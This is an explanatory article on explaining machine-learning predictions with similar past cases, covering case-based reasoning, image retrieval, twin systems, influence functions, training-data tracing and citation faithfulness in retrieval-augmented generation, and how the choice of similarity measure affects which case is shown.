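# Explaining predictions by similar past cases: case-based reasoning, image retrieval and learned similarity

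## Explaining a prediction by pointing to similar past cases

Explanation by similar cases supports a computer model's prediction with past examples that resemble the new case and have known outcomes. Doctors reason this way when they recall earlier patients, as do lawyers when they cite precedents. In machine learning, where programs learn from examples, the practice grew out of two older fields, case-based reasoning and content-based image retrieval.

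Suppose a model classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy. It predicts pneumonia for a new X-ray and, next to the prediction, displays an earlier X-ray from a patient who had pneumonia. The earlier X-ray and its diagnosis together form a case, and the collection it came from is the case base. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used this diagnostic task in experiments with people who had no medical training.

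A viewer who accepts the pairing reasons by analogy that, because the two X-rays look alike in ways that matter for pneumonia and the earlier patient had it, the new patient probably has it too. Because the earlier X-ray is presented as an explanation, the viewer will also tend to make a less obvious inference, that the model answered "pneumonia" because of what the two images share. A radiologist can check the inference about the patient by comparing the images, but comparing them can't establish why the model gave its answer.

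*Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as information, beyond the output itself, that a person can use to verify the output. Even accurate models need this kind of checking. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others. The pattern in the records was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

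### Distance in a learned space

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a procedure shows it labelled examples and adjusts those values until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The network works in stages, called layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. An X-ray enters as a list of brightness values, and the network ends by producing a diagnosis. Researchers usually take the list produced just before the diagnosis as the image's embedding. Liu and colleagues used embeddings of 512 numbers.

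If the embedding had only two numbers, every X-ray would be a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Training pushes the pneumonia dots to the right and the healthy dots to the left, because the network can then classify them with a line between the two groups. Suppose a new X-ray lands at (6, 4), and the stored cases are two pneumonia cases at (7, 4) and (6, 6) and a healthy case at (2, 1). Their distances from the new X-ray are 1, 2 and 5, so the pneumonia case at (7, 4) is the nearest neighbour. The learned space is this sheet together with the way of measuring distance on it. A space with 512 directions can't be drawn, but distance is calculated the same way, by subtracting one list from the other number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

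We can also use the dots on the sheet to predict without drawing a line. A k-nearest-neighbour vote finds the k stored cases closest to the new one and adopts their most common label. If k is 5, and the five closest dots are four pneumonia cases and one healthy case, the vote is pneumonia. Those five cases, and the distance measure used to select them, are the whole reason for the answer. The method is only as reliable as its assumption that similar things lie near each other, which *On effectively predicting autism spectrum disorder therapy using an ensemble of classifiers* states explicitly.

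That premise is hard to check in a learned space because the axes of the graph paper have no labels. Moving right might correspond to more haze in the lungs, while moving up might correspond to the patient's build, the make of the X-ray machine, or nothing a person could name. Training rewards the network for putting the two diagnoses on opposite sides of a line, but it puts little direct pressure on where two pneumonia cases lie relative to each other. Closeness on the sheet therefore reflects how the network arranges cases, and researchers have to ask people whether it also matches a similarity they find meaningful. Most of the work on explanation by similar cases depends on the answer.

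### Case-based reasoning

The idea of solving problems from stored cases is older than the neural networks that now measure how similar cases are. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) introduce it with a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier. They assume that important symptoms reminded him of the earlier patient, rather than hair colour, so he reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment. The difficulty is identifying which similarities matter, since any two patients are alike in countless ways and only a few of them bear on the diagnosis.

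Aamodt and Plaza trace the field to Roger Schank's work at Yale, published in 1982, on how people use memories of earlier episodes to guide them through new ones. Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group, then built CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza count as the first case-based reasoner. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Its memory grouped episodes by the features they shared and filed each one by the features that set it apart, so a search could follow the branches to the best match. In law, Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts built HYPO, which used past cases to build and assess arguments for both parties rather than to find one right answer.

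Out of this variety Aamodt and Plaza distilled a cycle of four steps, which the field still uses:

1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution, adapting it where the problems differ.
3. Revise the proposal after testing it in the world or submitting it to an expert.
4. Retain whatever was worth learning, as a new case in the case base.

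An X-ray model that displays a similar past image performs only the retrieval step of case-based reasoning. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, observe that this is generally true when cases are used to explain another system. Such a model also lacks much of the knowledge that case-based reasoning used. Aamodt and Plaza expected a typical case to have rich contents and an internal structure, unlike a bare list of feature values with a class label. Some of the systems they describe also used general knowledge of the subject to work out why two cases matched and how strongly. CASEY, a program for heart failure, stored the causal explanation of the diagnosis with each patient's case. The distance between two embeddings measures how strongly two cases match without explaining why, so the viewer has to guess the reasons.

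### Image retrieval and the semantic gap

Researchers in content-based image retrieval met the same difficulty. Their systems take an image as the query and search a collection by what the images show, not by their captions. In December 2000, Smeulders, Worring and colleagues reviewed 200 references from the field in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*. They traced its beginnings to a 1979 conference in Florence and a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in 1992, shortly before the web made huge numbers of pictures widely available.

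Early systems measured colours, textures and simple shapes, and called two images similar when those measurements agreed. Smeulders and colleagues give the example of two photographs with certain shades of blue in their upper parts. Matching them this way helps separate outdoor scenes from others, but it doesn't identify the blue as sky. They blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on the failure to recognise the "semantic gap", the difference between the information a program can extract from an image and what the image means to a particular user in a particular situation. Because of this gap, images with similar measurements may not have the similar meaning the user is looking for.

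The size of the gap depends on the collection. Smeulders and colleagues expected it to be smaller in what they called narrow domains, where images vary little and in predictable ways, than in a general photo archive. Chest X-rays seem to be a fairly narrow domain, which helps, but a gap remains because two X-rays can match in nearly everything a program measures and still differ in the one faint shadow that a doctor cares about.

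In *Mind the Gap*, Hare, Lewis and colleagues divided the distance between a raw image and its full meaning into steps. The raw image is followed by numerical features, then objects, then the names of the objects, and finally the full meaning of the scene. A system can detect people and buildings but miss that the picture shows a demonstration with police and students. They noted that most automatic work at the time tried to get from features to names, while real users mostly phrased their requests in terms of meaning.

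Medicine was a natural place to combine the two traditions because radiologists already compare difficult images with reference cases. *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* describes the same four-step cycle for radiology, which starts with a search for similar reference cases.

### Neighbours from a neural network

Leake complained in 1996 that neural networks could not explain their decisions, whereas a case-based system could show the user the actual prior cases. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quote this contrast and conclude that a system can offer past cases as evidence for a prediction even when an opaque model made it.

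In 1999, Caruana and colleagues described a way to use similar cases to explain predictions from methods that are not themselves case-based. Lipton, who credits them with the idea, describes the procedure for a neural network. One trains the network as usual, passes the stored cases through it, and keeps each case's embedding, the numbers from the hidden layers between input and answer. A new image goes through the same network, and the program reports the stored cases whose embeddings are closest. The embedding serves as an index to the case base, replacing the symptoms and causal states by which earlier programs filed their cases. Poché and colleagues point out that distances between raw inputs describe the data and reveal little about the model, so explaining the model requires comparing cases by its internal numbers or its own weighting of the features. Later work, such as *Twin-Systems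 to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), pairs a trained network with a separate case-based "twin" that finds the cases.

Codella and colleagues think learned embeddings have closed part of the semantic gap. Networks trained to predict labels have become good at returning neighbours with the same label as the query. A "meaning gap" remains, because those neighbours need not agree with any overall human sense of similarity. For example, in one of the collections in their experiments, a person without medical expertise had sorted the melanoma images into 20 groups of lesions that looked alike, and a neighbour with the same label as a melanoma query could come from any of those groups.

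### Justification, neutral support and what a shown case must do

Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways of showing a person retrieved cases. In justification, the program supports its prediction by showing the nearest case with the predicted label. In neutral support, it shows the nearest case from every class without revealing the prediction, and the person decides. For the chest X-ray, justification shows an earlier pneumonia picture next to the word "pneumonia", while neutral support shows a pneumonia picture and a healthy picture side by side without a prediction.

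Justification searches only the cases with the predicted label, so it always returns a supporting case, even when the prediction is wrong. If the model mistakes a healthy chest for pneumonia, the program still returns the closest pneumonia case. The viewer can catch the mistake only by noticing that the two pictures do not match, which requires the model's distances to correspond to visible differences.

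Neutral support also depends on visible similarity. Liu and colleagues assume that people will naturally choose the label of whichever picture looks most like the new one. If neither picture resembles it, the choice is close to a guess. They also reject human accuracy as the only goal, because a designer could push people towards an answer by pairing a close example of one class with a deliberately distant example of the other. They pick the nearest case from each class to keep the evidence balanced.

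For both uses, a shown case should therefore be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Liu and colleagues take this to mean choosing the case by the model's own distances. A person should also be able to see the resemblance.

These demands can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a standard image classifier separated butterflies from moths with high accuracy, but the nearest neighbour it found for a test picture did not look much like it. A second network, trained only to imitate human judgments of similarity, found a much better look-alike. The classifier had made its prediction without the second network, so offering that look-alike as the reason for the prediction would be what Liu and colleagues call "persuasion rather than justification".

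In the user study *Cases Are King*, the similarity of the prior case to the new situation affected how convincing people found an explanation and how much they trusted it. A designer who wants trust therefore has a motive to show the case that looks most similar, regardless of what the model relied on. Lipton warned more generally that tuning explanations to satisfy people may make them plausible but misleading.

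A visible resemblance can mislead even when the retrieved case really is similar by the model's own measure. Poché and colleagues imagine two objects that are both red and round, where a person concludes that the prediction depended on colour but the model used shape.

A single space might still serve both demands. Liu and colleagues doubt that one model can match the best classifier and also reproduce human similarity perfectly, but they expect a good compromise to help people decide. They trained a network jointly on labels and human similarity judgments to find one.

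### Other explanations that use examples

Similar cases are easy to confuse with other examples that a program might show. A counterfactual shows what would have had to be different for the model to give another answer. In the survey by Poché and colleagues, which covers only examples from real data, it is the closest case to which the model gives another answer. For the pneumonia X-ray, that would be the closest X-ray that the model classifies as healthy. A prototype represents a whole class and need not be especially close to the new image, although some networks make their predictions by comparing inputs with prototypes. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes a network that classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because it resembles a particular prototypical 3. An influential training example is one whose removal would noticeably change the model or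 its prediction. It explains where the model's behaviour came from, and it may look nothing like the new image.

In *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025) reviewed 101 studies, selected from 300 records, and sorted the systems by how the cases relate to the prediction. In pure systems, case-based reasoning makes the prediction and the same cases explain it. In twin systems, such as the X-ray model with its look-alike, a separate model, often a neural network, makes the prediction and the case-based part only explains it. Hybrid systems add other tools, such as scores for how much each input feature contributed. They found relatively little work on hybrid systems.

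Pradeep and colleagues report that most of the literature deals with static explanations, which do not change with the viewer's questions or situation. Many systems present the retrieved cases as generic instances without indicating which is most relevant to the viewer, so a radiologist and a patient would get the same explanation.

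## Making sure the cases shown are the ones the model used

Whether a displayed case counts as a reason for a prediction depends on how the program found it. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the displayed cases produce the prediction, so the viewer can conclude that the program gave its answer because of them. In a twin system, a neural network produces the prediction, and a separate search uses the network's embeddings or feature weights to find similar cases. If these capture what the network does, the viewer can conclude that the network processed the new case much as it processed the old ones. If a search measures similarity independently of the model, the outcomes of the cases it finds are evidence about the new case, but not about how the model made its prediction.

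### Neighbours that make the prediction

*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) gives an example of a vote among five neighbours. A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip's design. Five numbers describe each logic gate, such as the number of steps to the chip's nearest output. To label a new gate, the program finds the five stored gates with the closest numbers and gives each one's vote a weight of 1/(d + 1)², where d is the distance between its numbers and the new gate's.

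| Label of stored gate | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 0 | 1.000 |
| Trojan | 1 | 0.250 |
| Trojan | 1 | 0.250 |
| Trojan | 2 | 0.111 |
| Benign | 2 | 0.111 |

The trojan gates account for 1.611 of the total weight of 1.722, or 93.5%. The paper gives 94.2% for these distances, which does not follow from its formula. The vote would also be "trojan" without weights, with a share of four out of five, or 80%.

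The model predicts directly from the stored gates, so deleting some of them from the case base can change the prediction. If the exact match at distance 0 is deleted, the next closest gate, a benign one at distance 2, takes its place and the trojan share drops to 73.3%. If the two trojan gates at distance 1 are also deleted, two more benign gates at distance 2 replace them. That leaves one trojan gate and four benign ones, all at distance 2, and the prediction changes to "benign".

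Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, tried to give neural networks this property. They passed each new image through a trained network and, at every layer, found the 75 training images with the closest internal numbers. For each possible label, they counted how many of these neighbours, across all layers, carried a different label. A label's score was the fraction of images in a separate labelled set that had at least as many neighbours disagreeing with their known label. They predicted the label with the highest score and called that score the prediction's "credibility".

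Suppose a small version has three layers and finds five neighbours at each. Of the 15 neighbours of a handwritten digit, 13 are sevens and two are ones. The label "7" therefore has two mismatched neighbours, and if 60 of 100 comparison images have two or more, "7" scores 0.60. The label "1" has 13 mismatched neighbours, and if only three comparison images have 13 or more, "1" scores 0.03. The prediction is 7, with a credibility of 0.60.

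Predicting this way barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. Credibility also dropped when the stored cases were poor matches for the input. On pictures of letters, the digit classifier's credibility averaged 6%, while the ordinary network's probability for its answer averaged 33%.

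In Papernot and McDaniel's main illustration of explaining by example, the classifier made its prediction without using the neighbours. A widely used image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had cited this as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel searched only the predicted class and retrieved the ten nearest training images, which showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. They conjectured that the ball had contributed to the prediction too. When they cropped it out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours were all white tennis players. The evidence for their conjecture came from this change to the photograph, since the retrieved images had only suggested it.

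### Twin systems

Most networks in use do not predict by a vote among neighbours. For these, Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, recommend a twin system, which they define as a neural network and a case-based reasoner running as separate modules on the same dataset. The reasoner searches for similar cases using a description of what the network has learned, usually a set of feature weights. If the network predicts a house's price, for example, the reasoner returns houses that are similar in the features the network weighs most heavily, along with their prices.

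Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that met the definition, describing 21 distinct systems. The earliest date from 1999, when a group in South Korea and Caruana's group in Los Angeles had the idea independently. The Korean group set one feature at a time to zero across the training set and measured how much the network's predictions changed, which gave one weight per feature for the whole dataset. Nugent and Cunningham later calculated separate weights for each new case. They varied its features slightly, recorded the network's predictions, fitted a simple weighted sum to them and used the resulting weights in the search.

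*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, by Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane, compares cases by how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Suppose a model prices houses at ten times a location score plus one times a size score. A new house scores 8 for location and 5 for size, so the contributions are 80 and 5. House A scores 8 and 9, and house B scores 6 and 5. House B is nearer to the new house if we compare raw scores, at a distance of 2 versus 4 for A. House A is nearer if we compare contributions, at a distance of 4 versus 20 for B, and its predicted price of 89 is closer to the new house's 85 than B's 65 is.

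A neural network has no fixed weights of this kind, so Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with existing methods. The best was DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the output and divides it among the features. They measured agreement, the share of test cases on which a vote among the retrieved cases gave the same answer as the network. Average agreement rose from 0.911 without weights to 0.990 with DeepLIFT for simple networks on seven tables of data, and from 0.849 to 0.996 for image networks.

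The lower figure for images came from the unweighted method, so it matters to anyone who retrieves cases by plain distance between embeddings. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the nearest neighbour in the learned space had the label the network predicted only 81% of the time.

The near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Kenny and Keane temporarily removed the training cases that the network misclassified. Leaving them in lowered the agreement but barely changed the ranking of the methods. When a network chose among several classes, each list also recorded contributions to the class the network had predicted, so two lists could be close partly because the predictions were the same. A twin can also produce the same answers as the network in a different way. Kenny and Keane accept that a twin comes closer to offering evidence for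 an answer than to describing how the network reached it.

Such evidence can still be informative, especially about mistakes. When their network misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, the twin returned three zeros that looked like sixes, which made the error understandable. Less is known about whether users benefit, since Keane and Kenny found adequate user tests in fewer than five of the papers they surveyed.

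### A search that takes nothing from the model

Whitten and colleagues also used their weighted vote to explain the predictions of another program, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In the reported experiments, XGBoost made the predictions and the neighbours only explained them, although one passage of the paper describes the neighbours as making the prediction. The search for neighbours compared the five raw measurements of each gate and used nothing that XGBoost had learned.

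They scored the result by "correspondence", the share of the neighbours' total weight that belongs to neighbours with the label XGBoost predicted. In the worked example above, a prediction of "trojan" would score 93.5%. The average across 11,392 test gates was 96.51%, which they present as strong alignment between the classifier and the precedents.

The average is less impressive than it sounds because 99.4% of the training gates were benign, so five gates drawn at random would give a prediction of "benign" an average score of about 99.4%. The 75.28% correspondence on trojan gates, which are the ones an engineer is looking for, is more informative because random draws would give a prediction of "trojan" an average score of less than 1%.

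Even a perfect score would show only that the neighbours' labels match the prediction. XGBoost might have flagged a gate because of its distance from an output, while the neighbours resembled it mainly in their inputs. The cases are still useful because each one comes with the original gate's circuit, line number and name, so an engineer can inspect it. They support the claim that the flagged gate is suspicious but don't explain why XGBoost flagged it. The look-alike butterfly that a separate network chose had the same weakness, which is why Liu and colleagues said that offering it as a reason was persuasion.

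### Similar cases and influential cases

Deleting a case has a different effect when a neural network makes the prediction. If someone removes the displayed pneumonia X-ray from the case base, the program displays the next nearest one, and the diagnosis stays the same. The X-ray helped set the network's adjustable values during training, but the network does not use it again after that. To find out how much the X-ray mattered, one would have to retrain the network without it.

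A past case is therefore similar to the new one if the finished network represents the two in similar ways, and influential if the network would have turned out differently without it. A case can have either property without the other. For example, a near-duplicate of the new X-ray may have had almost no influence, because the network learned the same thing from hundreds of other X-rays.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced to this field in 2017, estimate the effect of leaving a case out without training the network again. The loss measures how far the network's output is from a given label, and the influence of a stored case is how much removing it would raise the loss on the new case. The method approximates this rise from the gradients of the two cases. A case's gradient lists how much its loss would change if each adjustable value in the network moved slightly. After correcting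 for how the network's values would settle without the stored case, the method multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A large positive result means that removing the stored case would make the network noticeably worse at giving that label to the new case.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* that influence functions are poor at finding similar cases. A few training cases have very large gradients, and multiplying by a large gradient gives a large result for almost any new case. Suppose the new case has the gradient (1, 0). A stored case whose gradient is (1, 0.1) points in nearly the same direction and scores 1, while one whose gradient is (20, 99) points almost at right angles and scores 20. In the experiments, the same few extreme images kept coming up, whatever the class of the new image. Cosine similarity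 avoids this problem because it compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths. It gives the two stored cases scores of about 0.995 and 0.2.

### Three checks for retrieved cases

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that any method of retrieving similar cases should pass. They ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using 500 test cases in each of ten repetitions.

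One way to test whether the retrieval depends on the model is to rank all the training cases by similarity to a new case, replace the model's learned values with random ones, and rank the cases again. If the search uses the model, the second order should be very different. A search that compares raw inputs always fails this test because it doesn't use the model. The trojan and butterfly searches would also fail, because randomizing the classifier wouldn't change their results.

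Another test is whether the nearest case has the predicted label. Explaining that an image is a cat because a similar image is a dog makes no sense, and Hanawa and colleagues expect users to stop trusting even an accurate model that gives such an explanation. Justification always passes this test because it searches only cases with the predicted label, so the test is informative only when the search covers the whole case base.

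For the remaining test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two large ones, A and B, and trained models to tell them apart. They then checked whether the nearest case to a new one came from the same original class. If A contained both cats and frogs, a frog would be a poor explanation for why a cat belonged to A. The researchers used only correct predictions for this test and confirmed beforehand that their models could still distinguish the original classes.

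| What the search compares | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, by distance | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last-layer embeddings, by distance | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Numbers from all layers, by cosine | Not on every dataset | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence function | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradients, by cosine | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The two right-hand columns give average success rates. Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing gradients by cosine, the only method that did well on all three tests. Its near-perfect score for class is partly due to the labels, because each gradient depends on the case's label as well as its content, and two cases with the same label tend to have gradients that point in compatible directions. The label-dependent part of the gradient did no better than chance on subclasses, so the subclass score of 0.753 must come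 from the rest of the gradient.

With the usual method, distance between last-layer embeddings, the nearest neighbour had the right class 88% of the time but the right subclass only 63.1% of the time. Comparing raw inputs found the right subclass 64.4% of the time, but the averages varied so widely between datasets and models that this small difference means little. The results still suggest that closeness in a learned space mostly reflects the label the network was trained to predict, and can miss finer similarities that a person would notice.

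Hanawa and colleagues call these minimal requirements. A search can depend on the model and still use features that did not affect the prediction. The tests also did not involve any people, and a shared subclass is only a rough proxy for a similarity that a person would accept.

### Tracing a language model's text to its sources

Language models raise the same problem. A user may want to know which text an answer is based on. That text may be training data or passages that the system looked up for the question.

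*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for text that appears in its answers. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish everything they trained on, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. From each position in an answer, the tool looks up the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps the most unusual of the rest (about one for every 20 tokens of the answer), and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they fit the topic. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes four and a half seconds.

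*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the procedure with a short biography of Celine Dion. One matching run is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and another begins "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". The tool always returns the longest match, so the break in mid-sentence means the training data contained both pieces but not joined together.

Such a match shows that the model could have learned those words from that document. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause of the output or as a citation that supports it. They chose exact matching because influence functions would need far too much computation on trillions of tokens, and they assume that documents with matching text are likely to be influential. As with the X-ray, deleting a document from the index would change the documents shown to the user but not the model's answer.

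Failing to find a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks an exact match into short fragments that many documents share. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell far behind another method because it no longer ranked the true source first.

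Matches may also cluster in the parts of an answer that matter least. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments by an OLMo model and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A small share is expected because decisions are short, but the tracing still provides almost no evidence of where the judgment itself came from.

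Retrieval-augmented generation gives the stored text a more direct role. The system searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer with citations. Removing a passage can change the answer, as removing a neighbour can change the vote in a nearest-neighbour classifier. But the model may instead answer from what it learned in training and add a suitable citation afterwards.

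Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the passage to write it. They found that up to 57% of citations were not faithful. Comparing the answer with its sources cannot show whether a citation is faithful, because a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) makes this point, and instead alters parts of the model's internal computation to see which of them affect its citations.

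In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

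After four copied words were planted in a passage, the model cited that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the statements tested on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the planted words, it cited the passage for none of these statements. Planting the words changes the evidence, so the model may have used them on the second attempt. Still, if four copied words can change a citation, the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

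Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers to search questions. These models' citations were no more faithful overall than the original model's, and one of the three did slightly worse. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

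## Choosing a measure of similarity

Before a program can find the nearest case, someone has to decide how it measures distance. The graph-paper example used straight-line distance, which counts both axes equally. Nothing about X-rays makes that the right choice, and with the same case base, the nearest neighbour can change under another reasonable measure.

### Three formulas

Weighted Euclidean distance is straight-line distance with a weight on each feature. For two cases x and y, whose first features are x₁ and y₁, it is

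d(x, y) = √[w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …]

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary distance.

Cosine similarity treats each case as an arrow drawn from the zero point and compares the arrows' directions:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (|x| |y|)

The sum in the numerator is the dot product of the two cases, and |x| is the length of x's arrow. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

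A learned linear metric, or Mahalanobis distance, also takes account of how differences in two features combine. With two features, whose differences are Δ₁ and Δ₂, it is

d(x, y) = √[m₁₁Δ₁² + 2m₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + m₂₂Δ₂²]

For any number of features, the formula is √[(x − y)ᵀM(x − y)], where M is the square table of all the m values. The original version calculates M from how the features vary together in the data. A learned version adjusts M to make the distance small between cases that should be close, such as those that share a label.

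Suppose we describe each X-ray by two scores, one for haze in the lungs and one for the patient's build. The new X-ray scores 6 for haze and 4 for build, and the case base holds three cases. In the last column, m₁₁ and m₂₂ are 1 and m₁₂ is −0.8.

| Stored case | Haze | Build | Distance, equal weights | Distance, haze weight 4 | Cosine similarity | Distance with pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
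| A, pneumonia | 6 | 7 | 3.00 | **3.00** | 0.963 | 3.00 |
| B, healthy | 4 | 4 | **2.00** | 4.00 | 0.981 | 2.00 |
| C, healthy | 3 | 2 | 3.61 | 6.32 | **1.000** | **1.84** |

With equal weights, the nearest case is B, a healthy chest. Raising the weight on haze from 1 to 4 makes A the nearest (the switch happens once the weight passes 2.25), and a program that copied its nearest neighbour's label would change its diagnosis to pneumonia. Under cosine similarity, C is the most similar case, because it has exactly half the haze and half the build of the new X-ray, so the two arrows point the same way. C is also the most similar with the pair term, which discounts a difference in haze when build differs in the same direction. This would suit data in which larger patients' X-rays look hazier.

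Hüllermeier (2020) argues in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* that default measures such as ordinary Euclidean distance typically do not give a meaningful notion of similarity. Features differ in importance, and the value of one can change how relevant another is. None of the three formulas can account for this dependence between features, because their weights are the same for every pair of cases. A more elaborate measure could, but users may not understand why it rates two cases as similar, and Hüllermeier expects them to reject a similar case as an explanation if they don't.

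### Scale, layers and the dispute over cosine similarity

The choice of units can change how much a feature counts. Recording a patient's age in months instead of years multiplies every age difference by 12, which has the same effect as giving age a weight of 144 when differences are squared. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by dividing it by its typical spread. This removes the effect of units, but it also gives features irrelevant to the diagnosis as much influence as decisive ones.

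Choosing a measure also means choosing which layers of the network to use. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, comparing numbers from all layers found the right subclass more often than comparing those from the last layer alone. This comparison used cosine similarity for all layers and Euclidean distance for the last layer, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gain.

Many programs compare embedding vectors by cosine similarity, assuming that a vector's direction carries the meaning and its length matters less. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that these scores can be arbitrary. They studied a simple recommender that gives every user and every item a list of numbers and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their two lists.

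Suppose a viewer's numbers are (3, 1), film P's are (1, 1) and film Q's are (1, −1). The predicted interest is 4 for P and 2 for Q, and the cosine similarity of the two films is 0. If we multiply every film's first number by 10 and divide the viewer's by 10, the predictions stay the same but the cosine similarity rises to 0.98. If we divide the films' first numbers and multiply the viewer's instead, the cosine similarity falls to −0.98, again with the same predictions. We therefore can't use the model's predictions to choose among these similarity values.

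The version that training produces depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One applies to the product of the two tables of numbers that the model learns, and it does not constrain this rescaling at all. In the extreme case where each list has as many entries as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the similarity between any two different items exactly zero. The other penalty applies to each table separately and yields a single set of cosine scores, but they do not settle whether those scores match meaning any better. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known groups, and the pattern of cosine scores varied greatly with the penalty and the rescaling. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties.

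Two networks with identical behaviour could use different cases to explain the same prediction. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on small neural networks. Cain multiplied the embeddings of a trained image classifier by a matrix that stretched some directions up to 20 times as much as others, then adjusted the final layer to cancel the change. Every prediction stayed the same, but about 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. Cain imposed the stretching deliberately, so the figure does not measure how much neighbours vary between ordinary training runs.

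Comparing contributions to the prediction, as Kenny and Keane did, avoids part of the problem. If one number in the embedding grows tenfold and its weight in the final layer shrinks tenfold, their product is unchanged. Cain suggests another remedy, whitening, which rescales the learned space until the embeddings vary equally in every direction. Ordinary distance in the whitened space is a Mahalanobis distance in the original one. Whitening fixes the scale by a stated rule, but that rule isn't based on what people find similar. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, the variance along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the least variable direction, even if it holds only noise, roughly 50 times as much as the most variable one.

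*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the problem is how people train the embeddings. Some training methods scale every embedding to length 1 before calculating the loss. Stretching one direction would then change the lengths, so the embeddings can no longer be rescaled freely. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos), so both measures choose the same neighbours. Bouhsine counts CLIP, a widely used model trained on images with their captions, among the safe cases.

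Bouhsine concedes that scaling the embeddings after training does not help, because the accidental stretching has already changed their directions. Ordinary classifiers like the pneumonia model are usually trained without the constraint on length, so the warning still applies to them. Steck and colleagues had already blamed the embeddings more than the cosine formula and suggested training with cosine similarity. The two papers disagree mainly about how widely the warning should apply.

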